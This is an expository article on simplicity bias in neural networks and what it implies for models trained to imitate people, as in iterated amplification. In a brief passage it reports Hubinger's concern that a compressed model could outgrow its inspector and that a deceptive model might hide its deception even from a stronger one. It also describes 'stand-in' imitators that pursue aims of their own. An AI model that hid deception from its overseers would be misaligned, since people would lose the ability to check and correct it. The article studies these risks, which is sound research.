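# Simplicity bias in neural networks and what it implies for models trained to imitate

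## Why many networks fit the same data, and what it means to copy a system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes it through several layers of multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear step between them, and produces an output, such as the label "cat". To train it, developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, called training data, and start from random weights. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small batch of the data, calculates which slight change to each weight would reduce the error on that batch, makes those changes and repeats.

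Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have many more weights than training examples. They routinely reach zero training error, meaning a correct output for every training example. Older statistical theory suggests that such models should do poorly on new data, because they can fit the accidents of their training data along with the pattern. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) recounts an experiment in which researchers put random labels on the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard image collection. Networks could still fit every label, in not much more time than the correct labels took. A network that has fitted random labels is useless on new photographs, so the ability to fit cannot explain why the same networks do well on new photographs when the labels are right.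 Something in the network or its training must favour some fitting solutions (functions or weights that reproduce the training data without error) over others. The leading candidate is simplicity bias, a tendency to favour functions with short descriptions.

### Counting the functions that fit

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies functions with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a table of 128 rows with a yes or a no in each. There are 2^128 possible tables, about 3 × 10^38. If one table is the target and 64 of its rows are the training data, then 2^64 tables, about 2 × 10^19, fit the data perfectly, because the other 64 rows can hold any answers. Only one of these tables matches the target on all the other rows.

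A learner that picked at random among the tables that fit the training data would have an even chance of being right on each hidden row. Mingard and colleagues plot such a learner for reference, and it does no better than guessing. Only about 83 million of these tables, or roughly one in 220 billion, make six or fewer mistakes on the 64 hidden rows.

The network is large enough to compute the bad tables, the ones that fit the training rows but get the hidden rows wrong. For this seven-input case, Valle Pérez and his co-authors used a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each, or about 2,000 weights for a table of 128 rows, and checked that it can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions. Yet networks like it predict hidden rows well when the target is simple, though not when it is complex. Every learner does badly on some targets, because all learners perform equally badly when averaged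 over every possible target, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A preference for simple functions helps only to the extent that the functions people want to learn are themselves simple.

### From weights to functions

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. A layer of 40 units has 40! possible orderings, a number with 48 digits. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes a network's weights to the input-output function they compute. Many settings of the weights map to the same function, and the number of settings can differ from one function to another.

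Suppose someone draws all the weights at random, for instance from a bell curve centred on zero, and records which function results. The probability that a particular function f comes up is the function prior, P(f):

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the full list of weights, p(θ) is the distribution they come from, and M is the parameter-function map. The term in square brackets equals 1 when the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the share of weight space, weighted by p(θ), where the network computes f. P(f) depends on the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and on the distribution of the random weights, but not on any training data.

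Training data then rule functions out. The posterior over functions is the function prior restricted to functions that fit the training data S, then rescaled to sum to one:

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not

The divisor P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, which is also the chance that a random draw of weights fits the data. Suppose only three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 in a million. Then P(S) is 10 in a million, and the posterior probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Conditioning on the data rules out every other function but keeps the ratios among these three the same, so any bias in P(f) among them carries over into the posterior.

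The posterior corresponds to a way of training called guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the data. This is far too slow for large networks, and nobody trains them this way, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define a separate quantity for SGD. They start SGD from random weights, stop it after the first pass through the data at which the network makes no training errors, and record which function it has reached. Repeating this between ten thousand and a million times gives an estimate of how often SGD arrives at each function.

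Nobody can list every possible photograph or text, so researchers identify a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs. With 100 test images and two possible labels, a function is represented by a string of 100 zeros and ones. Two networks that agree on those 100 images count as the same function, even if they would disagree on the next one. This matters for copying, because a network that counts as a copy under this definition may still behave differently from the original on new inputs.

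### Measuring simplicity

The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. In the seven-input case, the object is the table's output column, a string of 128 bits. A very short program can produce a column of 128 zeros. Most columns have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are 2^128 possible columns but fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits.

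No algorithm can compute K exactly for every object, so experimenters substitute a measure that they can compute. Lempel-Ziv complexity, the usual choice, comes from a method of file compression. It reads a string from left to right and cuts off a new word whenever it reaches a stretch that has not occurred before. Consider two strings of 16 bits:

- 1010101010101010 splits into three words: 1, then 0, then all the rest, because the rest only repeats what came before.
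- 0110100010111001 splits into seven: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and a leftover 1.

Both strings contain eight ones and eight zeros, so counting digits would not distinguish them. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 4 here. The alternating string scores 12 and the irregular one 28. A score of 28 is not the length of the shortest program for a 16-bit string, so the measure is better read as a ranking of strings by complexity.

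Another weakness of the measure is that the string depends on the order of the table's rows, which is not part of the function. Valle Pérez and his co-authors listed the rows in numerical order and judged the effect negligible. They also tried several other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression that computes the function. The measures broadly agreed, though they differed in which regularities they detected.

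In these terms, simplicity bias is the claim that P(f) is large for functions with low K and falls steeply as K rises, at a rate limited by a bound from information theory. This bias does not guarantee that the function a network favours is the right one. When Mingard and colleagues trained a strongly biased seven-input network 1,000 times on a given target, each time from fresh random weights, the runs produced many different functions, and the most common one was typically simpler than the target.

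### When the target is a system to copy

When a network learns a table of yes-or-no answers, a result that is slightly too simple gets a few rows wrong. The consequences are different when developers train a model to stand in for a person, or for a system built around a person. Such a model is called an imitator here, and its target is the person or system whose outputs developers train it to reproduce.

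One plan for building very capable AI systems depends on this at every stage. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks that are too hard for a person to perform or judge unaided. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines their answers into a reply. The person and the copies together make a slow system that is somewhat better than the model alone. Developers then train the model to predict the slow system's answers directly from the questions, a step now called distillation. The improved model replaces the old one as the person's helper, which improves the slow system, and the cycle repeats. To save the person's time, the proposal adds another model that learns to predict the person's decisions and generates most of the training answers.

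In the published tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written program and used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding where an item lands after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle. The method learned all five almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers did, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the program, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They state that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

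The ideal behind the scheme is called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person who can consult copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. If the tree stops at five levels and everyone above the last level asks ten subquestions, it holds 11,111 people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the model would reach HCH only with unlimited data, size and training time. The target may not even be realizable, meaning that no setting of the model's weights reproduces it exactly. A model that answers in one pass what the tree would answer through thousands of consultations has to compress that process, and Hubinger thinks the method needs heavy compression to compete with other ways of training.

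He also sees a danger in compression. In his version of the scheme, the person uses the previous model to help inspect each new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. A model that compresses its targets well enough could become stronger than they are, so an inspector strong enough to check the targets might not be strong enough to check the model. He adds that a deceptive model might be able to hide its deception even from a stronger inspector. Since each copy becomes the helper in the next round, its faults carry over into the next target.

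### What counts as a copy

The weakest sense of copying is agreement on the training inputs. In the seven-input case, 2^64 tables agree on those inputs, and nearly all of them are useless as copies. A stronger sense requires the same output on every input, trained or untrained. Only one table meets this requirement, although a great many weight settings compute that table. The strongest sense requires the imitator to reach its outputs by the same steps as the target and with the same aims.

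The shuffling task shows how a model can match a system's answers on every question without copying its method. To find where an item lands after 48 repeats of the same shuffle, a person with helpers could ask where it lands after 24, then where an item in that position lands after 24 more, and split those questions in the same way. A model might instead follow the item until it returns to its starting place, say after 5 shuffles, and conclude that 48 shuffles leave it where 3 would. Both methods always give the right answer, but their internal steps have almost nothing in common. Christiano and colleagues write that the learned procedure "will generally not mirror the structure used in training", and they count this as an advantage because solving a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving its pieces separately.

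The model's method doesn't matter for shuffles, but it is harder to ignore when the target's answers depend on a person's judgement of what makes an answer good. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines replies. Tests can check an imitator's outputs on only a finite number of inputs, so confidence in its other outputs has to come from some belief about why it gives the answers it does.

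A faithful copy is an imitator that also matches the target on untrained inputs, and for the same reasons. A compressed stand-in fits the training data with a shorter computation than the target's and behaves differently from the target elsewhere, possibly because it is pursuing something else. P(f) and the posterior are relevant to whether the imitator's outputs match the target's on untrained inputs. They group together all weight settings that compute the same function, so they give no direct information about how the imitator computes its outputs or what it aims at.

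### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether the architecture or the training algorithm selects the function a network learns. Mingard and colleagues made this measurable in their 2020 paper. If SGD arrives at each function about as often as guess-and-check would, then P(f), which the architecture largely fixes, explains most of the selection. If the frequencies differ widely, SGD adds an important bias of its own. The 2025 paper takes a mixed view. It attributes large networks' ability to generalise at all to the bias in P(f), but says that SGD may add useful biases, and suggests that these probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

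Researchers also disagree about which kind of imitator training selects. Some argue that it will tend towards a faithful copy, because with enough data no other model can score better than an exact one. Others reply that training data are finite and many models fit them equally well, and that a stand-in, a short computation with aims of its own, may be easier to reach than a long computation that reproduces a person's reasoning. This dispute depends partly on whether simplicity bias comes from the architecture or the training algorithm. If guess-and-check predicts what SGD finds, it makes sense to compare how much weight space faithful copies and stand-ins take up. If SGD's path through weight space matters a great deal, training might seldom reach stand-ins even if they fill most of the space that fits the data, or often reach them even if they fill little of it.

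## Random networks mostly compute simple functions

If the architecture mostly determines which functions are learned, simplicity bias should already be present in P(f), before any training. The main theoretical reason to expect this bias comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the lengths of programs.

### Why a probable output must have a short description

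Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any fixed procedure, or map, that turns inputs into outputs. One of their examples takes a sequence of RNA letters and returns the shape into which the molecule folds. If someone picks inputs at random, some outputs may turn up far more often than others. Dingle and his co-authors propose a ceiling on how often an output x can turn up:

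P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(x) + b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input produces x, and K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually its Lempel-Ziv score. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output of complexity 20 has a probability of at most about one in a million, and an output of complexity 40 at most about one in a trillion.

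The derivation starts with a way to describe outputs in few bits. Let f be the map, and let its inputs be all the strings of n bits. A short program that contains f and n can run f on all 2^n inputs and list the outputs with their probabilities. The program may take impractically long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length.

The program then gives each output on the list a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable outputs. If four outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their codewords can be 0, 10, 110 and 111. The codeword for each output x has exactly −log2 P(x) bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader knows where each one ends. For other probabilities, a standard method called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding produces codewords of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits.

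The program and the codeword together identify x. Since K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x, it cannot exceed the length of this one:

K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(f) + K(n) + a constant

An output that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a codeword of about 11 bits, so if the map is simple, the output must be simple too. Rearranging the inequality gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(f) + K(n) + constant). The constants a and b then account for the leftover terms and the mismatch between K and its computable estimate. Dingle and colleagues tested this last approximation on examples but did not prove it.

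The bound needs several conditions. The map must be simple, with K(f) and K(n) far smaller than K(x) for a typical output, because otherwise the leftover terms dominate. There must be many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs so that probabilities can differ. The map must be nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias towards any output. It must also not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression algorithm cannot compress.

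A map that breaks the simplicity condition can favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and his co-authors filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied strings of 32 bits by it, and set each number in the result to 1 or 0 depending on its sign. The calculation resembles one layer of a neural network. Some outputs appeared much more often than others, but an output's complexity did not predict how often it appeared. Describing this matrix takes 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of any output, so the output depends mostly on arbitrary details of the matrix. When they instead built the matrix from a single regular row, shifted by one place for each new row, the bias towards simple outputs appeared.

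For maps that met the conditions, the bound worked well. RNA sequences of 55 letters can fold into about 10^13 shapes, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of these shapes account for half of all sequences. The ceiling closely followed the upper edge of the measured probabilities. To set its slope, the authors needed only the number of possible outputs, N_O, and the highest complexity among them:

a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃

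This formula leaves a gap in the argument because a map with no bias can also satisfy it. With b = 0, the ceiling for the most complex output is 2^(−log2 N_O), or 1/N_O. Every output would have that probability if all were equally likely, so an unbiased map never exceeds the ceiling. Valle Pérez and colleagues, who applied the bound to neural networks, acknowledge that it does not prove that a map is biased. It shows only that if some outputs are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple.

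The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be improbable, and the probabilities of many outputs in the examples fell far below it. A follow-up, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), derives tighter bounds by including the complexity of the inputs, and finds that outputs further below the limit come from simpler inputs. If an output is simple and few inputs produce it, each of those inputs can be identified by describing the output and giving the input's position in the list of inputs that produce it, so each has a short description. For a neural network, this would mean that when random weights rarely produce a simple function, the weight settings that do compute it are unusually regular.

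### Sampling networks with random weights

Valle Pérez and his co-authors apply the bound to the parameter-function map. A program for this map has to read the weights, place them in the architecture and evaluate the network on every possible input. The program's length grows slowly with the number of inputs to the network, while the number of bits in a typical function's table doubles with each added input. For large enough networks, the map is therefore simple compared with its typical outputs.

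A function of seven yes/no inputs is too small to meet this condition strictly. Its output table has 128 bits, the length of 16 characters of text, and it is hard to imagine a program that short describing a neural network. At this size the theory is only a guide to what to look for, and the evidence has to come from sampling.

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled their seven-input network, which is built from ReLU units. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The researchers drew up to 10^10 sets of weights, counted how often each function appeared, and ranked the functions from most to least common. They used bell curves and uniform distributions of several widths, which made very little difference to the ranking curve. The curve fitted Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

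P(r) = 1 / (r ln N_O)

Here r is the rank and N_O = 2^128 is the number of possible functions, so ln N_O is about 89. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 per cent and the rarest a probability of about 3 × 10^−41, a range of 39 orders of magnitude.

Most of that range is extrapolation. A sample of 10^10 draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^−10, which the formula reaches at a rank of about 100 million, while the ranks go up to 3 × 10^38. If the formula holds throughout, every doubling of the rank adds the same share of the probability, 1/128. Half of all random draws would then land on the top 2^64 functions, which are only one in every 18 billion billion of all the functions. Given the network, the rank of one of these functions is enough to identify it and takes at most 64 bits, whereas almost every table of 128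 rows takes about 128 bits to specify. In this sense, a typical random network would compute a much simpler function than a typical table, but seldom one of the very simplest.

The direct evidence on complexity covers only the most common functions. In a sample of 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once, because their true probability could be far lower than one in 100 million. By Zipf's law, functions with a probability above one in 100 million account for only about a sixth of all draws.

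Direct counting is impractical for larger networks. With two labels, there are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 photographs, so no labelling would come up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities with an approximation that becomes exact as layers grow infinitely wide. In that limit, a random network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, known as a Gaussian process, whose shape depends on the architecture. They checked the approximation against direct counts from 10^7 random networks on ten images of handwritten digits, and the two agreed closely.

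They used this method on 1,000 images from CIFAR10 and a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. They drew 250 sets of random weights and compared the probability of each resulting labelling with its complexity, measured as the share of images for which some slight alteration changes the label. Labellings with higher probability were simpler. This extends the seven-input result to a realistic architecture and real images, although 250 draws is a small sample and the probabilities are estimates.

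Valle Pérez and his co-authors also linked the function prior to performance on new data. A theorem from learning theory, the PAC-Bayes theorem, turns P(S), the chance that random weights fit the training set, into a limit on the error rate ε of guess-and-check:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The researchers trained a convolutional network on 10,000 handwritten digits, sorted into two classes. The formula guaranteed an error rate below 13.4 per cent, and the actual rate was 2.3 per cent. For CIFAR10 photographs, it guaranteed an error rate below 48.5 per cent, hardly better than random guessing, and the actual rate was 32 per cent.

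The guarantee for the digits implies that P(S), the probability that a random network fits all the training labels, is roughly 10^−620. That is far too small to find such a network by random sampling, but coin flips would match all 10,000 labels with a probability of only about 10^−3010. When the researchers replaced more and more of the correct labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. Random networks are therefore far more likely to match real labels than scrambled ones. The guarantee applies to a network trained with SGD only if SGD finds functions with probabilities similar to those under random sampling.

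### Proofs that the bias exists

A proof that networks are biased has to examine how a particular kind of network turns weights into functions, because the bound does not show the bias. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) does this for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Many versions also add a constant, called a threshold term, to the total, but the paper's main theorem covers perceptrons without one.

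Let T be the number of rows in the function's table whose output is yes. The theorem is that T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. It requires only that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, as is the case for the usual bell curve centred on zero.

A perceptron with two inputs shows why. Suppose its weights have sizes 1 and 3, and consider the four ways of choosing their signs:

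| Weights | Total for 00 | Total for 10 | Total for 01 | Total for 11 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| −1, 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, −3 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1, −3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

Each choice of signs gives a different T, and all the choices are equally likely, so all the values of T are too. Mingard and his co-authors prove that this holds for any number of inputs and almost any sizes of weights.

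A perceptron with seven inputs and random weights outputs no on all 128 rows with probability 1/128, whereas a table filled in by coin flips does so with probability 2^−128. Each other possible value of T, the number of rows with a yes, also has a total probability of 1/128. Exactly seven of the functions a perceptron can compute have a single yes, so their average probability is 1/896. Many more have a T near 64, so each of those is much less probable on average.

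In this theorem, "simple" means low entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly a table splits between yes and no, and it is lowest when all the answers are the same. It depends only on the number of yeses and noes, so a regular alternating table has the same entropy as an irregular one with the same counts. When Mingard and colleagues sampled seven-input perceptrons, they found a further bias that the theorem does not cover. Among functions with exactly 64 yeses, the seven most probable were the alternating table and its equivalents, each of which repeats one of the inputs.

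The 2019 paper also proves that, for ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width, adding a hidden layer never raises the average entropy of the functions on any set of inputs. This holds if the network has no threshold terms or if these vary enough, and with small threshold terms it holds once the network is deep enough. The reason is that each added ReLU layer makes the network's outputs on two different inputs more strongly correlated. In experiments with many layers, almost every random network gave a single answer to all inputs, with half of these networks answering yes and half no. Such functions are as simple as possible but cannot distinguish between inputs, so more simplicity bias is not always better.

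Mingard and his co-authors also report exceptions. If the inputs are made of −1s and 1s instead of 0s and 1s, a perceptron without a threshold term always outputs yes for exactly half of all possible inputs, because opposite inputs get opposite outputs. The bias towards low entropy returns as layers are added. Other researchers had found settings under which random networks appeared to have no bias. Mingard and his co-authors attribute these results to very large random weights combined with activation functions such as tanh. An activation function is the nonlinear step inside each unit, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

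De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, measure a function's simplicity by how many bits of an input must change before the answer changes. Their theorems cover networks with n-bit inputs, any number of very wide hidden layers, and weights drawn from a bell curve. For ReLU networks and large n, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits away. If the bits of an input are flipped in random order, the number of flips before the answer changes grows in proportion to n. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, it was about n/3. For a function picked at random from all possible functions of n bits, the nearest input with a different answer is typically one bit away, and changing the answer takes two random flips on average.

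For a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784. The nearest image with a different answer would be about 4 pixels away, while random changes would have to alter about 260 pixels. These distances differ because changing one pixel moves the network's raw output, the number whose sign decides the answer, by only about 1/√n of its usual size. Random changes push this number up as often as down, so it takes many of them to change its sign. Choosing the most effective change each time takes far fewer.

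These theorems also show that a short description is not enough to make a function probable. The parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd, takes a few words to define, but changing any one bit flips its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that random networks compute it with a probability exponentially small in n. The theorems support a bias towards functions that rarely change between similar inputs, which is one kind of simplicity, and researchers dispute which kind matters most.

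The proofs concern untrained networks, but the paper also reports training 400 networks with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Their average accuracy on new images was 98.8 per cent. For random patterns of pixels, the distance to the nearest image that the network classified differently stayed close to the value predicted for untrained networks, while for real digits it was larger. In a smaller set of 20 networks, this distance was about 10 pixels for new digits that were classified correctly and about 2 for those that were misclassified. Training on this task changed the function near the data and left it much as the theory predicts elsewhere.

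In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink studies why such maps are biased, using a machine made of layers of logic gates in which each node is a yes/no function of all the nodes below it. A mathematical theory, confirmed by computer experiments, shows that the distribution of the machine's outputs becomes exponentially biased towards simple ones as layers are added. This result makes it less likely that the bias is peculiar to ReLU units, although logic gates are very different from the weighted sums in a neural network.

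### Which design choices produce the bias

The sampling experiments and most of the proofs used ReLU units. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied other designs in *Neural Redshift* and concluded that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. Random networks of each architecture tend towards a particular level of complexity, which is low for the popular architectures.

They gave random networks two numerical inputs and computed the output at every point of a grid, which produces a greyscale picture of the function. One of their measures of complexity splits the picture into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by strength, so pictures that change rapidly score higher than smooth ones. They also used a similar measure based on polynomials and a Lempel-Ziv measure, and the measures largely agreed.

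Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use, behaved almost the same way. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the researchers added layers or enlarged the weights. De Palma and his co-authors had already noted that in tanh networks, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer can shrink exponentially with depth. Mingard, Rees and colleagues later used tanh networks to vary the strength of the simplicity bias.

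Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity close to its lowest level for every activation function. Multiplying signals by one another, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity. The width of the layers had no effect, which fits the argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues that adding weights to a network that can already compute every function should not change P(f) much.

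Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up waves of fixed frequencies, with random weights setting the strength of each wave, and its random functions look like static. Its map from weights to functions is easy to describe, yet simple functions do not dominate, which illustrates the gap in the bound. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless at predicting new data. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data did well on new data. They got the same result after changing how the experiment measured error, but not after switching to the unbiased network.

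Some of the experiments used ordinary training to test whether a network's complexity before training affects what it learns. In one task, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of whole numbers by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks fitted the training examples for every divisor but predicted new examples well only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers scaled up the signal entering each unit, and the faster-changing labels needed more scaling. Not every activation function worked, so matching the network's complexity to the task's helps but is not sufficient.

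In another task, a simplicity bias can favour the wrong function. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, and both the digit and the intensity of the colour predicted the right answer. Networks strongly biased towards simplicity relied on the colour. Networks of medium complexity were best at reading the digit, and accuracy on the digit fell again at higher complexity. The colour rule fits the training images with a simpler computation than reading digits, much as a simpler function can fit the outputs of a more complicated target.

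The evidence is weaker for language models. Teney and his co-authors tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with random weights in place of its trained ones. They gave each random network one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the highest-scoring one. Averaged over 1,000 networks, the sequences were fairly compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues had also found in an earlier paper. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the small networks. However, a sequence generated from one starting token reveals much less about a network's function than a full table of answers, and always choosing the top-scoring token may itself encourage repetition.

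Teney and his co-authors note that they worked mostly with small models and that their results do not rule out an additional bias from gradient descent. Training can still reach complex functions even where simple ones fill most of the weight space. They leave open whether these complex functions lie at isolated points or in large connected regions.

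## The view that training inherits this bias

Nobody builds a useful model by drawing random weights, so a bias in P(f) matters in practice only if it survives training. A group of physicists and computer scientists at the University of Oxford has made the fullest case that it does. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

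The new term, P(S|f), is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the training labels if f is the true function. In most statistical problems the data contain noise, so the likelihood takes many values and favors functions that fit more closely. When a network is trained to zero error on clean labels, the likelihood is 1 for a function that reproduces every label and 0 for any other. Only P(f) can therefore make one fitting function more probable than another.

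Simple arithmetic shows that guess-and-check inherits the bias for every architecture. SGD moves downhill instead of sampling, so in principle it could reach a tiny region of weight space as easily as a vast one. The claim that SGD also inherits the bias therefore depends on measurements.

### Counting where SGD arrives

In 2020, Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD found each function with that function's posterior probability. In their main test, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They used the full million training runs, each on 10,000 images, and identified each resulting function by the labels it gave to 100 other images. There are 2^100 ways to label those images, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a network this size could in principle produce any of them while classifying every training image correctly.

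Guess-and-check would take too long on 10,000 images, so they estimated its results by drawing a million labellings from a Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues had used the same infinite-width approximation, without the conditioning, for untrained networks.

The two samples shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the draws from the posterior. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. On average, SGD's networks got 1.88 per cent of the 100 images wrong, and the posterior's got 1.61 per cent wrong.

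A factor of ten is a small discrepancy here, because if all the labellings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^−30, and neither method would ever have produced the same one twice. More than half of all possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. The posterior still concentrates on that tiny fraction, because the average probability of a labelling falls exponentially as its errors increase. Labellings with more errors also tended to be more complex. SGD never reached the labellings with many errors, so Mingard and his co-authors could not check whether its frequencies fall in the same way across the whole range, and they only conjecture that they do.

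They found similar agreement for photographs of clothing, film reviews and a small set of measurements of the ionosphere, with several architectures and four common variants of SGD. The agreement was weaker with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classification, possibly because the posterior then needed a further approximation. Changing a convolutional network's architecture by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, cut its average error on clothing from 2.25 to 1.96 per cent. The most accurate labelling they found became noticeably more probable in both the trained networks and the posterior, so at least part of the improvement was already present before training.

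Mingard and his co-authors have only heuristic explanations for the match. How often SGD arrives at a function depends on the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD ends up there, while the posterior depends on the volume of weights that compute the function. Basin size and volume need not be equal, but when the volumes of two functions differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, SGD would need a similarly large bias toward the smaller one to change their ranking. They also point to the evolution of RNA. Natural selection is also a search, yet the RNA shapes found in nature are largely the ones that random sampling produces most often, apparently because a search reaches the common shapes first. Training that stops as soon as the errors reach zero may work the same way.

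### Where the match weakens

If large differences in volume explain the match between the optimiser and the posterior, the match should get worse when those differences shrink. Mingard and his co-authors tested this by replacing 20 per cent of the training labels for the digits with random ones, which weakens the posterior's bias towards accurate labellings. On 50 test images, the labellings that both methods found held 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability but only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's, so about three quarters of the optimiser's runs ended in labellings that never appeared in the posterior sample. The optimiser's average error was also higher, at 13.4 per cent against 5.8 per cent for the posterior. People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so the data used to train a model to imitate a person may resemble the noisy digits more than the clean ones.

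The settings of the training algorithm also affect the error. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error on the digits was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Making the steps four times as large reduced the second figure to 2.14 per cent. Mingard and his co-authors call such differences second-order. They can matter a great deal in practice, but a typical function that fits the training images gets half the test images wrong, and the first-order question is why SGD avoids those functions at all.

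Results from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, are harder to interpret. The labellings it produced covered 77.5 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 65.8 per cent of SGD's. In this test, idealised gradient descent predicted the behaviour of real SGD less well than random sampling did. The researchers suspected that the infinitely small steps were responsible but had not confirmed this.

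The method is also hard to extend much beyond 100 test images, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed. All the tasks had two possible answers, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the agreement is little evidence about other kinds of input.

### Turning the bias up and down

Ordinary networks prefer simple functions and also predict well, but this does not prove that the preference causes the good predictions. Nearly all ReLU networks are biased to about the same degree, so some other property they share could be responsible. Mingard and colleagues (2025) therefore used tanh networks, whose bias they could adjust.

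The networks had seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The researchers drew each weight from a bell curve whose variance was σw² divided by the width of the layer, so σw sets the typical size of the weights. When σw is well above 1, two almost identical inputs become less alike as they pass through the layers, until the network treats them as unrelated. Physicists call this regime chaotic. In a supplement to the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove that the function prior of a chaotic tanh network becomes uniform at infinite depth. The prior of a ten-layer network is partway to uniform at σw = 8 and much like a ReLU network's at σw = 1.

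The researchers picked a target function and trained a network on 64 of its 128 rows, using a variant of SGD, until it made no errors on them. They then tested the network on the other 64 rows. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target and each value of σw. The σw = 1 networks made far fewer mistakes than the σw = 8 networks when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

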